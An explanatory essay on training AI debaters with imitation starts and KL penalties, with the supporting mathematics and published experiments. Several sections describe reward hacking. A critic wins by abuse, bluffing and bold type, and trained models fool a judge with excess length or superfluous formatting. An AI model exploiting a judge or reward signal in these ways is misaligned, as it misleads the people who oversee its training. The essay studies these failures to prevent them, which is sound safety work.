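# Keeping AI debaters close to human argument: imitation starts and KL penalties in debate training

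## What debate training is and why debaters drift from human argument

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue over an answer, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and the training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People can already train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot do it themselves, by recognising a good result, such as a robot's backflip. For harder tasks, a person may miss a subtle flaw even in the finished answer, so the paper proposes training a second system to find it.

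### The game and its intended equilibrium

In the original game, two debaters (models that train to win debates) see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making a fixed maximum number of short statements. The judge, a person or a model standing in for one, reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses. Both debaters can share the same weights, so a model can improve through self-play (playing against copies of itself), as the strongest Go programs do. After training, users can skip the debate because they need only the opening answer.

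The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to survey every argument about every destination, because the debaters follow a single line of argument and each has a reason to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

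Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim is true, they hope that honesty wins at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In this intended equilibrium, the best play is to give honest answers and substantive criticism. Later designs often split the roles between a proposer, who gives an answer, and a critic, who attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of this design at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The proposer's reward is r, the share of the judge's votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

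A result from complexity theory supports the hope. A judge that is a fast computer program can settle problems in the class NP, roughly those whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one answer together with its evidence. With perfect debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class computer scientists believe is far larger. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below a million and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

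The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake. In real training, debaters have limited computing power and judges make mistakes. The one experiment in the 2018 paper shows how a fallible judge affects debate. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier named 59.4 per cent of digits correctly from six random pixels, while the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the debates. Both players searched for their moves with full access to the judge, so the 88.9 per cent figure measures strong play against a fixed judge, not the outcome of training. The successful lies exploited the judge's weaknesses and clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For instance, a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8.

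Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training might fall short of their equilibrium. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would miss arguments rather than try to mislead, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". They also described how self-play might cycle. Both debaters could become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, and then one of them could return to lying and win for a while. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary written the same year by two of the three authors, adds that they had no theoretical guarantee about how self-play would perform and that humans might be poor judges.

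More training may help if the debaters have not yet learned the best strategy. But when a poor judge rewards the wrong thing, the best strategy is itself the wrong one, and more training brings the debaters closer to it.

### How a critic learns abuse

Suppose the question in a debate is whether a price that falls by 20 per cent and then rises by 20 per cent ends up where it began. The proposer says it does, because the two changes cancel. One critic might reply, "Start at 100. The cut leaves 80. A fifth of 80 is 16, so the price ends at 96." Another might attack the answer without identifying an error: "This answer is a DISGRACE. It contains a fatal error that no competent judge could excuse. Reject it."

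Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of the proposer's answers are right, and that the judge rejects a wrong answer in 70 of 100 debates after hearing the arithmetic and in 90 of 100 after hearing the abuse. Against a right answer, an honest critic has little to say and wins perhaps 10 debates in 100. The abusive critic still wins 90, because its speech does not depend on the answer. Over right and wrong answers together, the honest critic earns 0.4 on average and the abusive critic earns 0.9.

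Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used in self-play, makes a speech more probable when it gets a higher reward than the alternatives. Abuse may begin as one speech in a hundred, but it gets more than twice the reward of a refutation, so after enough updates the critic writes little else. The proposer then loses nine debates in ten whether its answer is right or wrong, so it cannot learn to answer correctly from its reward.

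This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when a critic started using bold type and bluffing. They think it is probably the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

Debaters can also drift in subtler ways than abuse. In self-play, the reward depends only on the verdict, so training doesn't specifically reward the kinds of arguments people make. In board games, self-play programs reach superhuman strength with strategies that people find hard to understand, as Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. This does no harm to the result in Go, because the rules determine the score and nobody has to follow the program's reasoning.

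*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an agent trained to play the board game Diplomacy without human data. The agent was superhuman in a two-player version but, in the full seven-player version, played poorly with any agent except itself. Debate also has two players, but the two-player result may not carry over, because a judge decides the score. The judge took no part in the self-play and shares none of the conventions that two copies of a model may have developed.

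### Demonstrations and a penalty for drift

One remedy is to start the debaters from human argument through imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce examples of human behaviour. For language models, this usually means supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example texts, here speeches from human debates. The result is an imitation prior, a distribution over arguments in which those that people would plausibly make are common and strange ones are rare. Irving and colleagues mentioned this option in passing, as a way to add demonstrations to reinforcement learning.

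A human start decides which speeches the debater tries first. It has no hold on what happens afterwards, and in the invented debate it would delay the slide into abuse without stopping it. The other remedy works for as long as training lasts. The designers keep a frozen copy of a reference model, the anchor (Jacob and colleagues speak of an "anchor policy"), and deduct reward from the debater in proportion to its distance from that copy:

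payoff = reward from the judge − β × KL(debater ‖ anchor)

The penalty weight β is the reward that the debater loses per unit of drift. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each option x, take the logarithm of the ratio between the debater's probability π(x) and the anchor's probability τ(x), and average these logarithms over what the debater actually does:

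KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / τ(x) )

Drift is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the anchor answers a bad argument with a worked example half the time and a general principle the other half, and training moves the debater to 90 per cent worked examples. The drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, which is small compared with a reward of 1 for winning. If the debater stopped using general principles altogether, the drift would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Drift also depends on the direction of the change, so moving from a 90/10 anchor to an even split would give 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

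The KL penalty is larger for behaviour that is rare under the anchor. A debater that always does something the anchor does with probability p drifts by ln(1/p) nats. If the anchor is abusive in one speech in a hundred, a critic that becomes abusive in every speech therefore drifts by 4.6 nats. This switch raises its average reward by about 0.5. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the deduction is 0.23, so the critic still gains overall. At a weight of 0.2, the deduction is 0.92, which exceeds the gain, though a smaller shift towards abuse would still raise the critic's net reward.

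Designers borrowed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots on human preferences. In RLHF, the judge's role is filled by a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in statistical terms that the penalty keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

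That reasoning applies fairly directly to debate when the judge is a model trained on human verdicts, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) proposed. Such a judge was trained on speeches by the debaters and has not been shown to be reliable on anything else. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used both remedies in one run, first fine-tuning on debate transcripts and then training through self-play with a KL penalty.

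The KL penalty keeps debaters close to whatever reference model it uses. In ordinary RLHF, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is most often a model already tuned to follow instructions. That kind of reference keeps debaters writing like a chatbot, so keeping them close to human argument requires a reference model trained on human argument.

### Human-like, judgeable and honest

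Human-likeness, judgeability and honesty are separate properties, so an argument can be human-like without being judgeable, or judgeable without being honest. An argument is human-like if a good model of human argument assigns it a reasonable probability. It is judgeable if the particular judge can tell whether it holds, so that the verdict depends on its merits. It is honest if the debater's own best information supports its claims and it does not mislead.

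People are good at bluffing and appealing to authority, so plenty of human-like argument is neither judgeable nor honest. In the debates of Arnesen and colleagues, one side always defends a wrong answer, so a model that imitates both sides learns to defend falsehoods fluently. An argument can also be judgeable without being human-like. In the prime-counting debate, the debaters halve an interval twenty times, which nobody does in ordinary argument, but the judge only needs to add, subtract and test one number. Honest arguments can be too hard for the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a lemma on page 1729 of a proof in a field the judge has never studied, and they are unsure whether a person could referee it.

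Accurate verdicts also don't prove that the judge assessed the arguments. In code and logic tasks, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals made the verdicts neither better nor worse. The judge may have been relying on the critic's opinion more than weighing its reasons. That works when the critic's opinion is sincere but fails when it isn't, as with the abusive critic above.

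How much honesty a design needs, and from which debater, is also debatable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney. They accept that it may lie, because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. The intended equilibrium is more demanding because it requires substantive criticism.

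A KL penalty directly affects only the first property, closeness to human argument. It penalizes speeches for being rare under the anchor, so a brilliant refutation that the anchor would produce once in a hundred speeches gets the same 4.6-nat penalty as equally rare abuse. Any benefit to judgeability or honesty would be indirect and is so far conjectural. People have long practice in assessing human arguments, and judges trained on human debates inherit some of that skill, so debaters may find it harder to win by trickery when their speeches stay close to human ones.

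Whether such an anchor is worth having depends on the answers to four questions. Do the debaters still try honest strategies, including ones that human debaters seldom use? Can the judge still assess the arguments late in training, when the debaters have had every chance to find the judge's weak points? What ability do the debaters lose by staying close to people who may argue less well than they could? Where does training settle, given that the penalty changes the game and may move its equilibrium closer to the intended one or further from it?

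## Adding the anchor to the training objective

The simplest case is a debater that makes a single speech against an opponent whose strategy stays the same. Let r(x) be the probability that the judge picks the debater after speech x, averaged over what the opponent might say. The debater makes speech x with probability π(x), and the anchor would make it with probability τ(x). Training with a KL penalty looks for the strategy π that maximises

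J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / τ(x) )

The first sum is the debater's expected probability of winning, and the second is its KL divergence from the anchor. If β is zero, the best strategy is to always give the speech that wins most often. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

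### The best strategy under a penalty

At the optimum, the debater cannot gain by moving a little probability from one speech to another. The derivative of J with respect to π(x) must therefore be the same for every speech. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the calculation, which comes down to

r(x) − β ln( π(x) / τ(x) ) = c

where c is the same constant for all speeches. Solving for π(x), and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the optimum:

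π*(x) = τ(x) exp( r(x) / β ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(x) exp( r(x) / β )

The debater's best strategy is to choose each speech with probability proportional to its probability under the anchor multiplied by exp(r(x)/β).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reaches the same answer by rewriting the objective as

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the debater's strategy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the only optimum, and the payoff of any other strategy falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from π*. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity to convert a shortfall in payoff into a divergence in nats. At β = 0.05, a debater whose payoff is within 0.01 of the maximum is within 0.2 nats of π*.

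In a debate of several turns, the debater controls its own speeches but not the opponent's replies. The formula still applies at each turn if r(x) is the debater's chance of winning after speech x minus the expected penalties on its later speeches.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update in which the anchor is the prior, the factor exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The smaller β is, the more strongly the judge's verdicts count as evidence. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so a debater can never learn a speech that is impossible under the anchor, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. In practice, language models give almost any text some probability, so unusual arguments carry a high penalty but remain possible.

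### Four arguments and three penalty weights

In this example, which uses invented figures, a debater can choose among four arguments. People often make two of them, the plain honest argument and the plausible falsehood. The other two, a correct but unfamiliar argument and a trick that exploits the judge, each appear once in a thousand speeches under the anchor. The last three columns give each argument's share of the debater's speeches at the optimum.

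| Argument | Anchor probability | Win rate | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest argument | 0.70 | 0.60 | 74% | 31% | under 0.01% |
| Plausible falsehood | 0.298 | 0.50 | 26% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| Correct but unfamiliar argument | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.2% | 18% | 8% |
| Judge exploit | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.2% | 49% | 92% |

Under the anchor, the plain honest argument is 700 times as common as the exploit, but the exploit's win rate is 0.35 higher. At β = 0.5, that advantage multiplies the exploit's frequency relative to the honest argument by exp(0.35/0.5), or about 2, so the honest argument is still about 350 times as common. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(7), or about 1,100, and the exploit becomes about 1.6 times as common as the honest argument.

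The correct but unfamiliar argument and the exploit are equally rare under the anchor, so they carry the same penalty. They differ only in this judge's score, which is slightly higher for the exploit, so the exploit scores higher overall at every value of β.

If designers lower β to allow good unfamiliar arguments, the exploit will become common first. A rare argument becomes more likely than a common one when β falls below the rare argument's advantage in win rate divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between their anchor probabilities. The exploit overtakes the plain honest argument when β falls below 0.35/ln(700), or about 0.053. The unfamiliar correct argument overtakes it only when β falls below 0.30/ln(700), or about 0.046.

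The plausible falsehood still makes up a quarter of the speeches at β = 0.5 because people often say such things. Its share falls at lower weights only because the judge catches it more often than it catches the alternatives. The penalty depends on how rare an argument is in human debate, not on whether it is honest, so it protects the judge only to the extent that exploits are rarer there than the good arguments they compete with.

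Training is also likely to depart from the formula when β is small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model can easily learn to repeat one successful output but may be unable to reproduce the exact mixture that the formula prescribes. It predicts that real models will tend to collapse onto a few outputs when β is small. In the example at β = 0.02, a debater that used the exploit in every speech would fall less than 0.002 short of the maximum payoff, so training would put very little pressure on it to preserve the unfamiliar correct argument's 8 per cent share.

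### Measuring drift token by token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole speech is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Calculating the exact KL divergence would mean adding up terms for every possible speech, and there are far too many. Training code instead samples speeches from the debater and estimates the divergence from them, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

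The most direct estimate, K1, adds up ln(debater's probability / anchor's probability) over the tokens of a sampled speech. Suppose the debater gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the anchor gives them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.3. The three terms are 0.69, 0 and 1.10, for a total of 1.79 nats. At β = 0.05, the deduction is 0.09. K1 is negative when the anchor assigns the speech a higher probability than the debater does. It equals the KL divergence only when averaged over many speeches.

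A common alternative, K3, takes the ratio ρ = anchor's probability / debater's probability for each token and sums ρ − 1 − ln ρ over the tokens. It is never negative, has the same average as K1 and usually varies less from speech to speech. The same three tokens give 0.63 nats under K3, so the two estimates can differ widely on a single speech.

Even an accurate estimate of drift can fail to limit drift if the code uses it in the wrong place. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that training makes high-drift speeches less probable, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues show that using K1 in the reward moves the model in the right direction on average. Using K1 in the loss has no effect on average, because its derivative, taken with each speech held fixed, averages to zero over the speeches the debater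 makes. Designers who put K1 in the loss would therefore add only noise to training while believing they had added a penalty.

Shah and colleagues tested these choices by training two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Runs with K1 in the loss were often unstable, and runs with K3 in the reward collapsed. K3 in the loss, which the widely used training algorithm GRPO made popular, was stable but biased, because it follows the gradient of the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. K1 in the reward, which is unbiased, produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. An answer checker supplied the reward in these experiments, so the models had no opponent and no judge to persuade.

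*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) analyses another estimator, K2, which is half the square of the log ratio. When K2 is used in the loss, it gives the right gradient on average for the drift at each token, if the model trains on its own fresh samples. But it leaves out the effect of early words on later ones. If an ordinary opening phrase tends to lead a debater into a strange speech, K1 in the reward penalises the opening phrase for that later drift, while K2 in the loss does not.

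### Why reward scale fixes the meaning of β

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. The optimum depends on the ratio r(x)/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum. In the table, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the same range as the vote shares that Kenton and colleagues use as rewards. If a loss were worth −1 instead, the difference between winning and losing would double, and designers would need β = 0.1 to get the results in the β = 0.05 column.

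Published values of β are therefore hard to compare. For example, Arnesen and colleagues report a β of 0.5 but multiply the judge's confidence by 7, so their penalty weight is about 0.07 on the table's scale.

Some algorithms rescale rewards during training, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Standard GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the win probabilities in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, every difference becomes ten times larger, and a β of 0.5 works like 0.05. In the table, that change raises the rate of exploits from one speech in 500 to half of all speeches. The effective penalty weakens further as the win probabilities within a group become more alike.

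Drift also adds up over the length of a speech, so a 200-token speech with an average drift of 0.02 nats per token has drifted by 4 nats. Some code may average the drift over tokens instead of summing it, which would make the penalty for this speech 200 times smaller at the same β.

### Other ways to anchor a debater

A human start without a penalty corresponds to β = 0, so in the example it can only delay the exploit. At first only one speech in a thousand uses the exploit, so a short run might end before most speeches use it.

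In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with another small model as the judge. The models learned to fool the judge even though it saw the correct answers, in one case by adding superfluous brackets and formatting tags. Without a KL penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from solving 37.5 per cent of test problems to 1.9 per cent, while with the penalty it rose to 55.5 per cent.

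The anchor in that experiment was the starting model, so the result supports the penalty but is not evidence about human-likeness. Ackermann and colleagues' own method, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward and needs no anchor, outperformed the penalty, reaching 67.8 per cent. When a fixed rule checked the answers in place of the judge, the KL penalty did not help. A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, solved 44.2 per cent of problems with the penalty and 52.1 per cent without it.

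A KL penalty limits total drift. A debater that copied the anchor would have no deduction, so at the optimum the deduction can't exceed the reward gained by drifting. With rewards between 0 and 1, that gain is at most 1, so the drift is at most 1/β nats. Jacob and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their game-playing algorithm. The 1/β limit is loose, because at β = 0.05 it allows 20 nats, while the optimum in the example drifts only 3.7. Jacob and colleagues also describe a well-known precedent for combining the penalty with a human start. AlphaStar, which reached expert human strength at the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human play and then trained through self-play with a KL penalty, partly to help it explore.

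With a continuing imitation loss, the designers mix in speeches from human debates throughout self-play and train the debater to make them more probable. According to Jacob and colleagues, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) combined reinforcement learning with such a loss so that their agents would fit in with a population's conventions. The method needs no frozen reference model, but it penalises a debater mainly for dropping human arguments and only indirectly for adding strange ones. Human transcripts also contain few of the odd positions that self-play reaches, so the loss may have little influence in those positions. A supervised loss works as a human anchor only if its examples are human, and the small supervised loss that Arnesen and colleagues used favours the debater's own winning speeches.

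With a hard limit, the designers set a maximum drift and the debater maximises its reward within it. The best strategy has the same exponential form as before, with β set so that the drift equals the limit. In the example, a limit of 3.7 nats leads to the same mixture as β = 0.05. If the debater then discovers a more effective exploit, a fixed penalty allows it to drift further, but a hard limit does not. Under a limit of 3.7 nats, an argument with an anchor probability of 0.001 can never take up more than 63 per cent of speeches, however often it wins. A limit of 0.15 nats would lower this cap to 5 per cent, but the cap would also apply to the correct unfamiliar argument.

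The easiest way to limit drift is to stop training when it reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, for the same drift, a KL penalty produces a higher learned reward than early stopping but no higher true reward. If that holds for debate, debaters trained with the penalty would win more debates than those trained with early stopping, but would be no more useful.

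Training can also limit something other than drift, such as the length of speeches. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer speeches until it won on almost every problem. They set limits of between 50 and 150 words for critiques and deducted reward for any excess. This prevented the hacking but left the critic less room to explain itself. A word limit blocks one known exploit, whereas a KL penalty discourages anything that is rare under the anchor, including exploits that nobody has thought of.

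Designers can also reduce the penalty over time. A heavy penalty early on keeps the debater close to human argument while it learns to win by ordinary means, and a lighter one later gives it more freedom. But if training continues for long enough at the final weight, the result depends only on that weight. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 still ends with the exploit in half of all speeches. Designers who use such a schedule must therefore hope that the judge improves in the meantime, or that training stops before it reaches the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues found that a decreasing penalty did better than a constant one on a summarisation task.

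### Refreshing the anchor

All of these methods keep the same human anchor throughout training. Many recent training runs instead replace the anchor at intervals with a copy of the current model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains why in its account of a method called ProRL. After a few hundred steps, the penalty for accumulated drift from a fixed anchor can dominate the objective, and the model stops improving. Resetting the anchor brings the penalty back to zero and lets learning continue.

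The formula for the optimum shows what happens to the original anchor. Suppose each stage of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. The first stage multiplies the anchor's probabilities by exp(r(x)/β). The second starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages, the debater's strategy is proportional to

τ(x) exp( k r(x) / β )

Ackermann and colleagues show that a single stage with a penalty weight of β/k would produce the same result. In the example, ten stages at the cautious weight of 0.5 give the results in the β = 0.05 column, where the exploit makes up 49 per cent of speeches. Twenty-five stages give those in the β = 0.02 column, where it makes up 92 per cent.

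The training logs would show little of this drift. In the tenth stage, the debater moves only 0.06 nats from its latest anchor but is 3.7 nats from the human one. Anyone who refreshes the anchor needs to keep the original model and measure drift from it too.

Resets don't always increase reward hacking in practice. Ackermann and colleagues tested them on summarisation, using a larger reward model as the ground truth. For a model with one billion parameters, the larger reward model scored the trained model's summary above the reference summary 62.2 per cent of the time with a fixed anchor and 78.1 per cent with resets. Resets also helped two of the three other models and made almost no difference to the third. With resets, scores from the reward model used in training were about what the formula predicts, but scores from the larger model were much better than in a single run with a weaker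 penalty. Ackermann and colleagues think that long stages lead training to flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. Nobody has shown the same for debate, where the opponent also changes between resets.

An anchor can also move continuously. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exponential moving average of the model's own past weights as the reference, so the anchor trails the model as it learns. Given enough time, a moving average limits total drift no more than repeated resets do.

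A debater can have both kinds of anchor at once. Suppose the designers penalise drift from the human model with weight β₁ and drift from the latest copy with weight β₂. Over many resets, the strategy settles at τ(x) exp(r(x)/β₁)/Z, where τ is the human model. A larger β₂ makes each step smaller but does not change where the strategy settles.

### Hubinger's assisted human

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed an anchor that changes during training but always includes a person. His post *Synthesizing amplification and debate* combines debate with imitative amplification, a method that trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. As the model improves, the person gets better help and gives better answers, which are harder for the model to imitate.

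In Hubinger's scheme, training begins with a question. A partly random rule determines whether the assisted person or the model alone supplies each argument. The debate ends when the assisted person accepts an argument as a sufficient answer, and the side whose arguments were more helpful in answering the question wins. The model then learns mainly from a reward for winning and a supervised loss that measures how far its answers differ from the assisted person's. A further penalty is meant to discourage catastrophic behaviour.

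Hubinger lists three ways of combining the reward with the supervised loss:

- Add them together with a chosen relative weight, which makes the supervised loss a continuing imitation loss.
- Maximise the reward while keeping the supervised loss below some level, using a constrained algorithm such as constrained policy optimisation. This is a hard limit, though on imitation error and not on KL divergence.
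- Make the supervised loss part of the reward. The model then receives a lower score for answers that differ from the assisted person's, much as it does when designers deduct a KL estimate from the reward.

Because the person has help, this anchor could give more weight to good unfamiliar arguments than a model of ordinary human debate would. In the example of the four arguments, with β = 0.1 and the original anchor, the unfamiliar correct argument gets 2 per cent of speeches and the exploit gets 4 per cent. An assisted person might understand the unfamiliar argument and use it in one speech in ten, in place of the plain honest one, but still almost never use the exploit. With a KL penalty of the same weight towards this new anchor, the unfamiliar argument would get 73 per cent of speeches and the exploit about 1 per cent. Changing β could not have reversed their order under the original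 anchor. The benefit depends on whether the person can tell the two arguments apart, and a model that has learned to fool the judge might also fool the person it is advising.

Hubinger also suggests annealing, or reducing the influence of one signal to zero over time. Fading out the supervised loss leaves pure debate at the end of training, while fading out the debate reward leaves pure imitation of the assisted person. Hubinger mostly prefers fading out the debate reward, so that competition helps the model learn early on and imitation determines the final result. A KL penalty that shrinks during training does the opposite, because it leaves the judge's reward as the main influence at the end.

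The length of the debates has a similar effect. If the assisted person always accepts the first argument, no debate takes place and only amplification remains. Longer debates bring the scheme closer to ordinary debate, and they should occur mostly when the first answer is inadequate. Hubinger proposed the scheme without an experiment. One commenter doubted that it would still reach debate's equilibrium when people who aren't playing to win supply some of the arguments.

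## Choosing the human material, with a published training run

To anchor a debater to human argument, designers can use transcripts of people debating or transcripts that a model wrote. They can also collect no debates and use an ordinary chatbot in place of a model of human argument. These sources differ in size and in the questions they cover, and "human-like" means something different for each.

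### Debates between people

One collection of human debates comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, for which 19 people debated and judged at New York University (NYU) between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The questions came from QuALITY, a hard reading-comprehension dataset, and concerned science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Two debaters read the story, and each defended an assigned answer, one right and one wrong. The judge could not read the story and relied on speeches of at most 750 characters each, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

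Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates. In a comparison called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 74 per cent of 96 consultancy sessions. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed. Some questions were flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 per cent.

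The 84 per cent figure is some evidence that judges will be able to assess speeches close to human ones, but only when both sides speak. When a human consultant argued unopposed for a wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40 per cent of the time.

The collection is small. Its 154 debates average 2.7 rounds each, at 1,319 characters per round, which comes to about 550,000 characters, roughly the length of one novel. That may be enough to teach a model how debaters write, but it gives little evidence of how often people make a rare argument. Arnesen and colleagues used 564 speeches from this collection. An argument that people make once in a thousand speeches has a 57 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. The anchor's probability for such an argument must come mostly from what the model learned before it saw any debates.

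The debates are also all about fiction, and the evidence is always a passage from the story. Fine-tuning on them therefore gives a model no examples of people arguing over a proof or a computer program.

*A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) contains 78,376 online debates from a ten-year period, about 500 times as many as the NYU project. It includes profiles of the participants so that researchers can study how people's traits and beliefs affect who wins. An anchor built from these debates would be based on far more evidence about which arguments people make. But "human-like" would then mean typical of people who argue online, who needn't expect an opponent to check their quotations against a source. Online disputes also often lack an agreed right answer, so designers could not easily tell which side was honest.

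### Model-written debates and chatbots

Models can write any number of debates on any subject. Most of the debate speeches that Arnesen and colleagues used for fine-tuning came from debates that Khan and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 Turbo for an earlier experiment. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 32 versions of each speech, and a judge model picked the best.

Picking the best of N versions moves the distribution of speeches by up to ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, or about 2.5 nats when N is 32. These speeches had therefore been somewhat optimised against a judge before debate training began. Keeping debaters close to an anchor built from them means keeping them close to a chatbot's most persuasive attempts rather than to human argument.

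Model-written debates can also be worse than human ones. In the NYU experiments, GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new material from the story as people did, and 35 per cent of their quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for people. Judges rated GPT-4's engagement with its opponents at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. A model that imitates such transcripts is likely to pick up the same faults. Khan and colleagues' selected speeches may be better, since the NYU researchers did not pick the best of several versions of each GPT-4 speech.

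The easiest option is to use an instruction-tuned chatbot as both the starting point and the anchor. It can respond on any subject, but a debater kept close to it will give the kind of answer that people like to get from an assistant. *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), an early post by samarnesen about the NYU training project, describes debates between two such models, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, before fine-tuning. Their speeches were vague and wordy, often ran out of space before reaching the main argument, and seemed to imitate a school debater, with openings such as "Good morning, judge".

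Fine-tuning on 102 human transcripts made the models briefer, more combative and better at using evidence. It also seems to have taught them slang, which became less common when the team added GPT-4 debates, bringing the total to 969 transcripts. With the same base model, a debater trained on the mixed set won more often than one trained on human debates alone. But the mixed set was more than nine times as large, so the result doesn't show which kind of transcript is more useful.

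Chatbots are also weak stand-ins because they tend to be bad at defending falsehoods. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant in the NYU experiments, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent if it argued for the right one. A debater that trains only against such an opponent gets little practice at exposing a good lie. For this reason, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns against relying on debaters first trained to be helpful and honest. More capable systems might later discover dishonest strategies that honest debaters had never learned to answer.

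Designers can mix the sources, but the KL penalty then allows human argument without doing much to require it. Suppose the anchor exactly reproduces a mixture of 22 per cent human speeches and 78 per cent GPT-4 speeches, the proportions in Arnesen and colleagues' debate data. A debater that always writes like GPT-4 drifts from the anchor by only ln(1/0.78), or 0.25 nats per speech. One that always writes like a person drifts by ln(1/0.22), or 1.5 nats.

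### When half the demonstrations defend a wrong answer

The NYU organisers assigned debaters their answers, unlike in the original game, and so could measure how often judges chose the correct one. But this means half of the demonstrations defend a wrong answer, usually one the debater could tell was wrong, and a model that imitates them all learns to do the same.

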